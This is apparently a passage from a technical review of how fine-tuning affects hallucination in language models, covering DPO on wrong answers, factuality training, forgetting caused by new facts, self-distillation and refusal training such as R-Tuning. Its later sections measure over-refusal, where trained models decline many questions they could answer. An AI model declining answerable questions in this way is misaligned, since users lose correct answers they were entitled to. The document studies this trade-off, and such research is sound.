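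A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the answers to the test questions, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the knowledge was already in the model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of right answers but barely lowered that of plausible wrong ones. The model trained on wrong answers separated the two more sharply, although its fine-tuning included no right answers.

They also compared three kinds of wrong answer. For a question asking which substance is a compound, "salt water" is a near miss, "reduce the energy requirements" answers a different science question, and "is playing the piano" comes from an unrelated test. Training on near misses worked best, but even the unrelated phrases gave about 70% accuracy, compared with 66% for ordinary fine-tuning, so some of the gain has little to do with recognising particular errors. Subtraction may, for example, cancel out a general preference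 for common wording.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested near misses in DPO on tasks where the model has to write its own answers. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs, to train one model to produce convincing mathematical reasoning with a wrong final answer. An automatic judge gave one of its wrong solutions a higher quality score than a correct solution. They then used such solutions as the rejected answers for three other models, which had already been through reinforcement learning for mathematics. The table gives average scores on seven tests, five of them in mathematics.

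| Model | Before DPO | DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | DPO with plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.4 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 24.0 | 24.8 |

The gains are at most 0.6 points, and scores rose on some tests and fell on others. The more reliable finding is that using ordinary wrong solutions lowered every model's average score. Di and colleagues found that these solutions mostly contained faulty logic. The plausible ones more often relied on a false fact or a misremembered theorem, so they are closer to hallucinations. Accurate marking mattered even more. When they stopped requiring the rejected solutions to be wrong, and applied DPO to a model without earlier reinforcement learning, its average on the mathematics tests fell from 33.3 to 27.0.

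Training on near misses seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' advice to avoid pairs of similar answers. Part of the explanation is that Hamdan and Yuret's method only ranks listed options, so probability cannot shift to an unlisted answer as it can in DPO. Also, two long solutions can both look convincing to a reader without being similar inside the model, which may represent them quite differently. A developer could use plausible errors as the rejected answers but discard the pairs that score highest on Razin and colleagues' similarity measure.

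### Preference training for factual accuracy

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used DPO to try to reduce factual errors. They had a model write several short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, split each biography into separate claims, and checked the claims automatically against Wikipedia. They then paired biographies of the same person and marked the one with the higher share of supported claims as the preferred answer. They did the same with answers about 150 medical conditions, and tested the models on new people and conditions.

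In biographies, 10.5% of the trained Llama 2 model's claims were wrong, compared with 25.2% for Llama-2-chat, Meta's chat version. In medical answers, the figures were 21.7% and 36.4%. The trained model's biographies also contained more correct facts than those written by the same model after ordinary fine-tuning (17.1 instead of 12.2) and fewer errors (2.0 instead of 5.2), so it did not improve just by saying less. Human checkers confirmed the improvement for an older model, rating 85% of the facts in its biographies as correct, up from 58%.

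Tian and colleagues also tried a version without Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used how often the most common answer appeared as a measure of truth. Training on these scores cut errors in the Llama 2 biographies to 2.1, though correct facts fell slightly, to 11.3. This supports Hamdan and Yuret's view that penalties can bring out knowledge the model already has, because no outside source had corrected the model.

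The choice of preferred answer can reverse the benefit. In an experiment in *FLAME* (2024), a model wrote the preferred biographies when it could look up documents and the rejected ones when it could not. The preferred biographies were more accurate, but training on these pairs increased hallucination. Training on pairs in which the model wrote both biographies without documents reduced it. The benefit may also be limited to the kind of question used in training. In *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024), nearly all preference methods improved the accuracy of biographies, the training task, but nearly all did poorly on other kinds of question.

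Ordinary preference data can mark a wrong answer as the preferred one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of a rater who prefers a confident, detailed answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the single word "Canberra". They had GPT-4o-mini label answers as factual or hallucinated, and swapped any pair in which the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one factual. For pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer, they also subtracted a margin of 100 from the gap in square brackets in the DPO formula, so that training keeps pushing strongly to widen the gap until it has grown by about 100.

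The table gives hallucination rates, which here mean the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for accuracy.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | Factuality-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
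| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. The factuality-aware version did better than standard DPO for every model, but it left Gemma-2-2B slightly worse than before training. Swapping the mislabelled pairs accounted for much of the improvement in some models. For example, swapping alone lowered the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 8.0% to 3.6%. It had little effect on Qwen3-8B, where most of the improvement came from the margin.

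The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned its preferences. But its scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample, with a correlation of 0.8. Only Qwen2.5-14B was tested on TruthfulQA, which doesn't depend on the judge. Its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with factuality-aware DPO and fell to 47.2% with standard DPO.

### Knowledge learned from penalised text

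To avoid a particular answer, a model may have to store some information about it. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether a model could later write text it had seen only in penalised examples. The test used random passwords rather than false claims, which a model might have seen in pretraining. Each password had 16 tokens, with 26 possible tokens in each position. Because the passwords were random, the model could do better than chance only by using information from the penalised examples.

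The main experiment used Pythia-160M, a small model with 160 million parameters, and 2,560 penalised passwords. Each appeared 60 times in the training data. Training had three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". Each of these appeared only once, so there was nothing to memorise.
2. DPO trained the model to prefer new random passwords to the 2,560 penalised ones after "regular". This made the penalised passwords extremely unlikely, which required the model to memorise them. Roger froze the second half of the network's layers during this phase.
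3. The model learned to write 95% of the penalised passwords after a different word, "reverse". The DPO training and the training on random passwords continued alongside.

The remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, never appeared after "reverse". The model had seen them only in examples that trained it not to write them. If it had only learned to write the other 2,432 passwords after "reverse", these 128 should have been no more likely than chance.

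On average, each token in these passwords became 13% more likely than chance, rising from a probability of 3.8% to about 4.3%. Over all 16 tokens, that makes a typical password about seven times as likely as chance, but chance is so low that the model would still almost never write one in full. The effect appeared consistently in eight runs. Roger measured it at its strongest point in the third phase, which could exaggerate it, but random passwords measured the same way stayed slightly below chance.

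The effect disappeared without the two different prefixes, or if the second half of the network was not frozen in the second phase. Freezing those layers probably forced the model to store the passwords in earlier layers, where later training could put them to another use. The withheld passwords also had to make up less than 25% of the total. Some other Pythia models did not show the effect.

This is a real but weak form of the worry that models learn the errors they train on. Training gave the model a strong incentive to reuse what it had learned to avoid, since "reverse" required that for 95% of the passwords. A developer could create a similar incentive by penalising false claims in ordinary answers while training the model to write some of the same claims after a "bad" control token or when asked to list common misconceptions. To test for this, the developer could leave some penalised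 claims out of the misconception lists used in training and check whether the model adds them anyway.

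## When the correct answer is new to the model

Penalising a model for giving a wrong birthday gives it almost no information about the right one, so developers usually add the right answer to the training data. But fine-tuning a model on facts it did not learn in pretraining can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. A dataset of corrections can therefore increase hallucination even if every correction is true and the model never repeats the answers marked wrong.

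### Known and unknown facts

To study this, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*) first sorted facts by how reliably a model could already give them. They asked a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 each short question using ten prompts, each with different example questions. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones.

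| Category | When the right answer appears | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | As the most probable answer under every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | As the most probable answer under some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only among the sampled answers | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
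| Unknown | Never | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, or passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, when the model reproduced every training answer, the unknown facts had clearly lowered accuracy.

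The harm grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. If K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole dataset, its accuracy in per cent was approximately

36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

Learning all the unknown facts in a dataset that is half unknown should therefore lower accuracy by about 4 points. Accuracy actually fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Training on unknown facts alone lowered accuracy much more. On highly known questions, none of which were in the training data, it fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

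Maybe-known facts were the most useful training examples. A model trained on them reached 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for one trained on highly known facts, mainly because it did better on other maybe-known questions.

Training on unknown facts about one subject also made the model less accurate on others. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to give answers that its existing knowledge did not support.

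### A fall of 15 points

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect as factual forgetting. The paper uses "hallucination" only for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. An invented birthday would not count if the model had never given the correct one.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 8,000 facts it already knew well and 8,000 it didn't know. The facts included the country a place is in and the language of a book. They tested the model on other facts of the same kinds that it also knew well. Accuracy reached 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. A copy trained only on the 8,000 known facts finished at 96%, so the unknown facts caused the fall,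 not fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, fell to about 85%, compared with at least 95% without the unknown facts.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly, dropping from about 64% to 43% on held-out maybe-known questions. Weakly known facts were an exception. Training only on highly known facts cut accuracy on weakly known ones from about 16% to below 5%, while adding the unknown facts left it at about 14%. Removing everything uncertain from the training data therefore also lowers accuracy on some facts.

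### Self-distillation and partial training

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. They trained the model on the known facts for one epoch, froze a copy, and continued training on all 16,000 facts with the loss

loss = − log p(r | q) + λ τ² KL(P_old ‖ P_new)

P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the frozen copy and the model in training give to each possible next token, and the penalty is averaged over the tokens of the text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two differ:

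KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens y of P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The temperature τ, set to 0.5, sharpens both sets before the comparison, as a low temperature does in sampling. The weight λ was 1.

The model can still learn a new answer with the penalty. Suppose the frozen copy gives Sydney 60%, Canberra 30% and Melbourne 10% as Australia's capital, and the training data says Canberra. The ordinary loss alone would push Canberra towards 100%. With these settings for λ and τ, the combined loss is lowest at about 68% for Canberra, 31% for Sydney and 1% for Melbourne, so Canberra still becomes the most likely answer.

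With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, even though the penalty did not include those facts. LoRA and three other methods, which instead limit changes to the model's parameters, ended with accuracy between 80% and 83%.

The other remedy is to train only part of the model. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and are thought to hold many stored facts. The table shows final accuracy in per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

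| Training | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, known facts only | – | 95.8 |
| Whole model | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Whole model with self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. This method suits a developer who wants to teach a format or a style. In the larger models, however, training all the attention layers still caused forgetting, and the models kept the old facts only when training was limited to a single type of matrix within those layers.

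Both remedies also helped on ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses. They had another language model find the facts in these examples and turn them into questions, then tested the fine-tuned model on facts it had known before fine-tuning. The last column, AlpacaEval, shows how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's responses to reference answers.

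| Training | Held-out facts at the end | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Standard training reached 86.9% on the held-out facts, then fell by 7.4 points. The test had only 229 questions, so the final gap between standard training and self-distillation is about 13 questions. AlpacaEval scores for the same untrained model varied by about a point either way, so self-distillation's small lead there is weak evidence of a real difference.

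### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the forgetting:

- **A habit of answering.** Every training example rewards an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. Any unknown facts should then do similar harm.
- **Limited capacity.** New facts displace old ones when the model runs out of room. The harm should then depend on how many facts it learns, whatever they are about.
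- **Interference.** A model represents similar subjects in similar ways, so storing a fact about one changes its answers about another. The harm should then depend on similarity.

To separate these, they invented between 1,000 and 1 million places and assigned each to a real country. Some had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. But training on a million places with plausible names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million with random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4.

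The fall was smaller when more of each name came from an identifier. With 10,000 places, it was 10.3 points for name-like names, 7.2 when one piece of each name came from an identifier, 3.8 when two pieces did, and 2.1 for full identifiers.

A simplified model of memory explains why similarity would matter. Let k be the list of numbers that represents a subject inside the model, and u the list that represents an answer. One training step on a new subject with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject by

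η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_new · k_old)

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answers the model was predicting for the new subject. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, and raises it more than learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece would.

The model's internal states support this account. Its representations of real places drifted by about 11% when it learned the name-like places, compared with 5% when it learned random identifiers. Self-distillation also kept the drift near 5%. However, the formula predicts only the order of the results, not their size. Similarity to real cities was 0.71 for name-like names and 0.45 for identifiers, on a scale where 1 means pointing the same way. That difference is much smaller than the difference in forgetting.

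The experiment also does not fully rule out the habit explanation. A random identifier is easy to recognise, so it could work like a control token, and the model could learn to give arbitrary answers about identifiers but not about ordinary names. Replacing one or two pieces of a name would weaken this cue gradually, just as it weakens similarity.

The identifiers are better evidence against limited capacity, since the model had room for a million of them. But capacity may still limit some models. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, mostly in English. It could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without losing its English, as long as the loss included a penalty much like self-distillation. Developers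 train some small commercial models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so capacity could limit those too, although this experiment measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they recalled facts.

### Hidden facts and erased facts

The timing of the damage varies between studies. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned them on new people. Recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the harm came late, and one likely reason is that most of their datasets also contained known facts. Adding the old biographies to the new data reduced the collapse in Zucchet and colleagues' models but did not prevent it. Stopping early may therefore protect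 a model only when the training data includes familiar facts.

Some of the lost facts are still in the model. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. Its recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. The first training steps pushed all its answers towards the kind found in the new data, which hid the old facts without erasing them. Once the model could tell the new people apart, pushing all answers the same way no longer helped, and training partly reversed the change.

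The model showed no such recovery after training on real products whose manufacturers it did not know. The kind of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the shared push stayed useful. But when the researchers removed the largest component of the change to each weight matrix, most of the old facts came back. Without this repair, a user would see the same wrong answers whether the facts were lost or only suppressed.

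### What a model says about unfamiliar subjects

Forgetting explains wrong answers about things a model used to know. When a model is asked about something it never knew, its answer depends largely on what fine-tuning taught it to say about other unfamiliar subjects, according to Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that a model cannot easily learn a separate answer for every unfamiliar training question, but can lower its loss by learning which answers are common among them. When a new question is unfamiliar, the model falls back on those common answers as a "blind guess".

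They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with four options. For familiar questions, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For unfamiliar ones, half were B and half were C. On the unfamiliar questions, guessing B and C at 50% each gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for an even guess over all four letters. As test questions became less familiar, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D. Another copy of the model, trained on unfamiliar questions with answers spread evenly over all four letters, moved towards an even guess instead. Similarly, a model trained to admit ignorance on unfamiliar questions did so more often as test questions became less familiar, but this didn't happen when the same number of training questions were given that response regardless of familiarity.

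In another experiment, close to training on marked errors, they trained models to judge whether answers to questions were right or wrong. Half of the answers to familiar questions were right, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were all right in one version of the training data and all wrong in another. The models learned to judge familiar answers well, but increasingly gave every unfamiliar answer the label that unfamiliar answers had in training. A label placed after an error trains a similar judgement. If all the marked errors in a dataset are about obscure subjects, the model could learn to call any obscure claim false.

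Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, studied unfamiliar claims in real instruction data. They split the responses in a public dataset into separate claims and repeatedly questioned a 4-billion-parameter model to check which ones it could already recall. They then built three training sets in which the model already knew all, half or none of the factual claims. Each set contained the same 302 refusals. The table shows the results when the trained models wrote biographies of 500 people.

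| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training only on known claims made the biographies more accurate, but the model wrote far fewer of them and gave fewer correct facts in total. This fits Kang and colleagues' explanation. In the training set with only known claims, refusals were the main example of how to respond to an unfamiliar subject. The other two sets also contained confident claims that the model could not recall, and the same 302 refusals had little effect there.

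### Corrections that teach new facts

*FLAME* has the closest test of a correction dataset. Training Llama 2 7B to prefer biographies written with documents over those it wrote without them increased hallucination. With documents, 55.4% of the model's claims were correct, compared with 39.1% without. Ordinary fine-tuning on the more accurate biographies produced a less accurate model (35.7% of claims correct) than fine-tuning on the others (37.9%). The preference training lowered accuracy further, to 23.5%.

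Training a model on biographies it generated avoids introducing new facts, but it does not reliably reduce hallucination. When Becker and colleagues applied the same idea to instruction data, 34.0% of the claims in biographies were correct, slightly below the 36.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training on a model's own answers can reinforce any errors they contain.

None of these studies trained a model to write a correction after a wrong answer, so applying their results to such datasets requires inference. The risk seems considerable, because collecting a model's errors selects for facts it doesn't know. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, 36% of the questions were unknown to the model. A developer who kept only the questions for which the model's most probable answer was wrong would keep all the unknown and weakly known ones and some of the maybe-known ones, so between 47% and 68% of the corrections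 would be unknown facts. The corrections would also concern real people and places, whose names resemble many others that the model has stored.

Masking the wrong answer would leave this risk in place, because the loss on the correction still trains the model to produce a fact it has not learned. Retry data for arithmetic avoids the problem because the correct step can be derived from the question.

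A developer could ask the model each question several times before training and keep mainly the corrections for questions it sometimes answers correctly. These resemble the maybe-known facts that worked best for Gekhman and colleagues. For the other questions, the developer could put a source passage containing the right answer before the correction. The model could then practise using the source to correct an error, and the contextual shadowing that Park, Zhang and Tanaka found suggests it would store little of the new fact.

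Self-distillation would let the model learn the unknown facts with less forgetting, but it could work against the corrections because the frozen copy still has the error the developer wants to remove. In the example above, "Sydney" kept a probability of 31%, so a chatbot that samples its answers would still give it often. Marek and colleagues' version of the penalty may suit corrections better. It applies to text that the model generated before fine-tuning, not to the training examples, so it would protect an error only where that text repeated it. When they taught a 1-billion-parameter model to write hardware descriptions in the language Verilog, this penalty almost entirely prevented losses on tests of science and general knowledge.

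## Fine-tuning models to say "I don't know"

A developer can avoid training a model on falsehoods or unfamiliar facts by leaving out both the wrong answer and its correction, and training the model to answer "I don't know" instead. This can sharply reduce false answers, but the resulting models also decline many questions they could have answered correctly.

### How R-Tuning works

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used the following procedure:

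1. They asked a pretrained model each question in a training set once and compared its answer with the correct one.
2. They put the questions it got right in a "certain" group and the rest in an "uncertain" group.
3. They kept the correct answers for the certain questions. For each uncertain question, they replaced the answer with one of 16 expressions of ignorance, such as "It is not known."
4. They fine-tuned the model on all the questions, with the ordinary loss on the replies alone.

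This is the replacement version. In the main version, every question keeps its correct answer, followed by a second question about whether the model is sure. The reply is "I am sure" if the original question was classed as certain and "I am unsure" if it was classed as uncertain.

### What a refusal costs

Evaluating a model trained this way requires knowing which questions it could answer before training. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025), who train with rewards instead, call a question known if the original model answered it correctly and unknown otherwise. Sorting the trained model's replies to each group into right, wrong and abstained gives an abstention confusion matrix.

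Suppose a test has 100 questions, 60 known and 40 unknown. The table compares the original model with two hypothetical results of abstention training.

| | Before training | Moderate refusal | Heavy refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, answered correctly | 60 | 42 | 19 |
| Known, answered wrongly | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Known, abstained | 0 | 15 | 41 |
| Unknown, answered wrongly | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Unknown, abstained | 0 | 30 | 39 |
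| **Accuracy on all questions** | 60% | 42% | 19% |
| **Accuracy on answered questions** | 60% | 76% | 95% |
| **Hallucination rate** | 40% | 13% | 1% |
| **Correct abstention** | 0% | 75% | 98% |
| **Over-refusal** | 0% | 25% | 68% |

The moderate model gives 42 right answers and 13 wrong ones, so its accuracy on answered questions is 42/55, or 76%. It abstains on 30 of the 40 unknown questions (a correct abstention rate of 75%) and on 15 of the 60 known ones (an over-refusal rate of 25%). The heavy model scores better than the moderate one on accuracy for answered questions, hallucination and correct abstention, but it gives 23 fewer right answers along with 12 fewer wrong ones.

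The published R-Tuning results have the same problem. With the replacement version, a 13-billion-parameter model reached 87.1% accuracy on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, compared with 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the 87.1% covers only the 44% of questions the model answered. The table converts some of Zhang and colleagues' results into rounded numbers per 100 questions. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options.

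| Test and model size | Ordinary fine-tuning: right | Wrong | Refusal training: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 13 billion | 67 | 33 | 38 | 6 | 56 |
| ParaRel, new kinds of question, 13 billion | 42 | 58 | 23 | 7 | 70 |
| MMLU, 13 billion | 43 | 57 | 24 | 18 | 57 |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 33 | 67 | 4 | 5 | 90 |

On ParaRel, refusal training removed about 28 wrong answers and 28 right ones. The smaller model's accuracy on the MMLU questions it answered rose from 33.3% to 46.4%, but it answered fewer than one in ten questions. Some of the lost right answers were worth little, since blind guessing would get 25% of MMLU questions right.

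Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as how long an invented animal lives. After training with the replacement version, every model declined at least 97% of them, while models given ordinary fine-tuning declined at most 35%. These tests contained no answerable questions, though, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

### Why the labels go wrong

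R-Tuning causes some over-refusal because it labels each question from a single answer, which is a noisy test of knowledge. If a model gets a question right half the time, R-Tuning is equally likely to label it known or unknown. A model that guesses blindly on a test with four options gets a quarter of the questions right, and R-Tuning labels all of these known. It also labels a question unknown when the model knows the answer but writes it in a form that the checker rejects.

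Asking each question ten times and keeping only those the model gets right every time or wrong every time removes most of the doubtful cases. A question the model gets right half the time has about a 0.2% chance (2 × 0.5¹⁰) of passing this filter. But a question it gets right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing, so the filter also discards much of what the model knows well.

Noisy labels can give similar questions opposite targets. If a model guesses the birthplaces of two obscure scientists and gets one right, it is trained to answer one question and decline the other, even if nothing inside the model distinguishes the two cases. The loss is then lowest when the model gives each kind of reply as often as it appears in the training data.

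As with the errors in retry data, a refusal can then become the most probable reply even when refusals are in the minority. Suppose 40% of a group of similar questions have "I don't know" as their target, and half of the model's other replies are "Paris". "Paris" then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, which is lower than the 40% for "I don't know".

Fine-tuning also changes which questions the model can answer, so the labels go out of date. The 13-billion-parameter model got 41.5% of the ParaRel test questions right before any fine-tuning and 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, probably because it had learned what form of answer each kind of question calls for. Labels based on the original model therefore mark as unknown many questions that the model could soon have answered. The refusals were good by the standard of those labels, since the original model had got only about an eighth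 of the declined questions right. The loss of 28 right answers appears only in the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. A developer could reduce this problem by fine-tuning briefly on familiar questions before labelling the rest.

### Labels from inside the model

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, used a model's internal activity to find the clearest training examples. They asked the model 10,000 trivia questions and trained a linear probe to predict, from the model's internal state at the end of a question, whether it would answer correctly. If x is the list of numbers representing that state, and the probe has learned the weights w and the constant b, the signed distance from the probe's dividing line is

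d = (w · x + b) / |w|

A positive distance d predicts a right answer, and a distance near zero means the prediction is unreliable. Among the questions closest to the line, the probe ranked a known question above an unknown one less than 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers applied the probe to a second set of questions and kept only the quarter farthest from the line. They used the correct answer as the training target when d was positive and "I don't know" when it was negative.

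They measured the results with a reliability score, which is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for abstentions. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of a precision and a recall. For the moderate model in the example above, right answers have a recall of 42/60 and a precision of 42/55, which gives an F1 score of 73%. Abstentions have a recall of 30/40 and a precision of 30/45, which gives 71%. The model's reliability score is therefore 72%. The heavy model gets only 55%, so this measure does penalise over-refusal.

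With Llama 3 8B, the new labels raised reliability on trivia questions from R-Tuning's 74.4 to 77.1. The gains were about 5 points on three question sets outside the training data. With Qwen3-8B, the gains were between 0.5 and 2.9 points. Training Qwen on the quarter of questions closest to the line gave 73.2 on trivia, compared with 77.6 for the farthest quarter, which supports the idea that ambiguous examples do harm. The simpler filter with ten sampled answers scored 76.2, compared with 75.0 for R-Tuning, a gain nearly half as large as that from the new labels.

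A higher reliability score does not always mean more useful answers. In one test where the prompt included a passage containing the right answer, R-Tuning answered 61.0% of questions correctly and 11.8% incorrectly. A version of the new method that read the model's state after its answer got 55.8% right and 9.2% wrong, but had a higher reliability score (69.3, against 63.7 for R-Tuning). That version lost about five right answers per 100 questions to avoid fewer than three wrong ones. When An, Lou and colleagues varied the share of training examples that kept their answers, accuracy and hallucination rose together. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning cannot eliminate both over-refusal and hallucination at the same time.

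### Refusals when the model has documents

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt, so what a model can answer also depends on what the search finds. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested refusal training in this setting. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with R-Tuning. They trained another copy, with irrelevant documents in the prompt, to give the correct answer if it knew the answer without the documents and to refuse otherwise.

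In the table, overall accuracy is the share of replies that were right answers or appropriate refusals. Over-refusal is the share of refusals among questions the model could answer without documents.

| Documents in the prompt | Measure | Untrained | R-Tuning | Trained with irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Overall accuracy | 42.7% | 45.7% | 48.7% |
| | Over-refusal | 0% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
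| Ten irrelevant | Overall accuracy | 29.0% | 45.7% | 62.0% |
| | Over-refusal | 35.5% | 67.8% | 27.0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | Overall accuracy | 86.3% | 83.0% | 78.7% |
| | Over-refusal | 0% | 6.6% | 17.1% |

Even without R-Tuning, irrelevant documents in the prompt made the model refuse about a third of the questions it could answer. R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. Including irrelevant documents in training lowered it, but also made the model worse at using relevant ones. It had learned to base its decision to answer or refuse on its own knowledge, even when the prompt contained the answer.

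Zhou and colleagues got better results by moving part of the decision outside the model. Their system compares how much the model's answers vary with and without the documents to judge whether the model knows the answer itself, can find it in the documents, or should abstain. With ten irrelevant documents, this raised the overall accuracy of the copy trained on such documents to 72.9% and cut over-refusal to 17.6%. The drawback is that the system has to sample many answers to each question.

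Documents that lack the answer can also lead a model to refuse when it should. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) used questions about the video game Minecraft, some about features that appeared after the models' training data and the supplied documents ended. They tested 40 setups, each a model with its reasoning mode on or off. A single search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of them compared with no documents. Letting the model request up to two more searches significantly lowered it again in 30, while average accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed (68.5% and 69.3%).

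This test also separates abstention from denying that something exists, which can look similar. Asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, one model said that the item did not exist and would therefore provide none. It does exist, and it provides four. Thakur and colleagues do not count such a denial as an abstention, because the model had no evidence for it.

### Tracing abstention to single examples

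Developers can also look for the parts of an ordinary dataset that teach a model to answer when it shouldn't. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this with influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example slightly more weight would change a chosen behaviour. The estimate is

influence = − g_behaviour · H⁻¹ g_example

The two gradients g play the same role as in the earlier account of how learning a definition changes the answer to a question. H describes how the slope of the training loss changes as the model's weights change. The behaviour measured here was the average log-probability the model gave to suitable abstentions on 300 questions that have no answer or rest on a false assumption.

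The researchers selected the examples with the most extreme estimates, which made up 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. In one, the prompt asked whether two musical works were similar "or not something you know", and the original response compared them anyway. Deleting such examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing their responses with abstentions worked much better, probably because it also showed the model how to respond instead of only removing a bad example.

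Rewriting the examples estimated to be harmful made a model with 7 billion parameters abstain on 63.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 46.9%. Rewriting random examples raised the figure only to 50.2%. However, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77.0% to 67.7%, and overall accuracy in deciding when to abstain stayed at about 70%. These averages imply roughly one additional mistaken abstention for every additional correct one. The gains were largest on the two kinds of question used to select the examples, so the method suits a developer who wants to improve abstention on specific kinds of question.

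### Stating confidence instead of refusing

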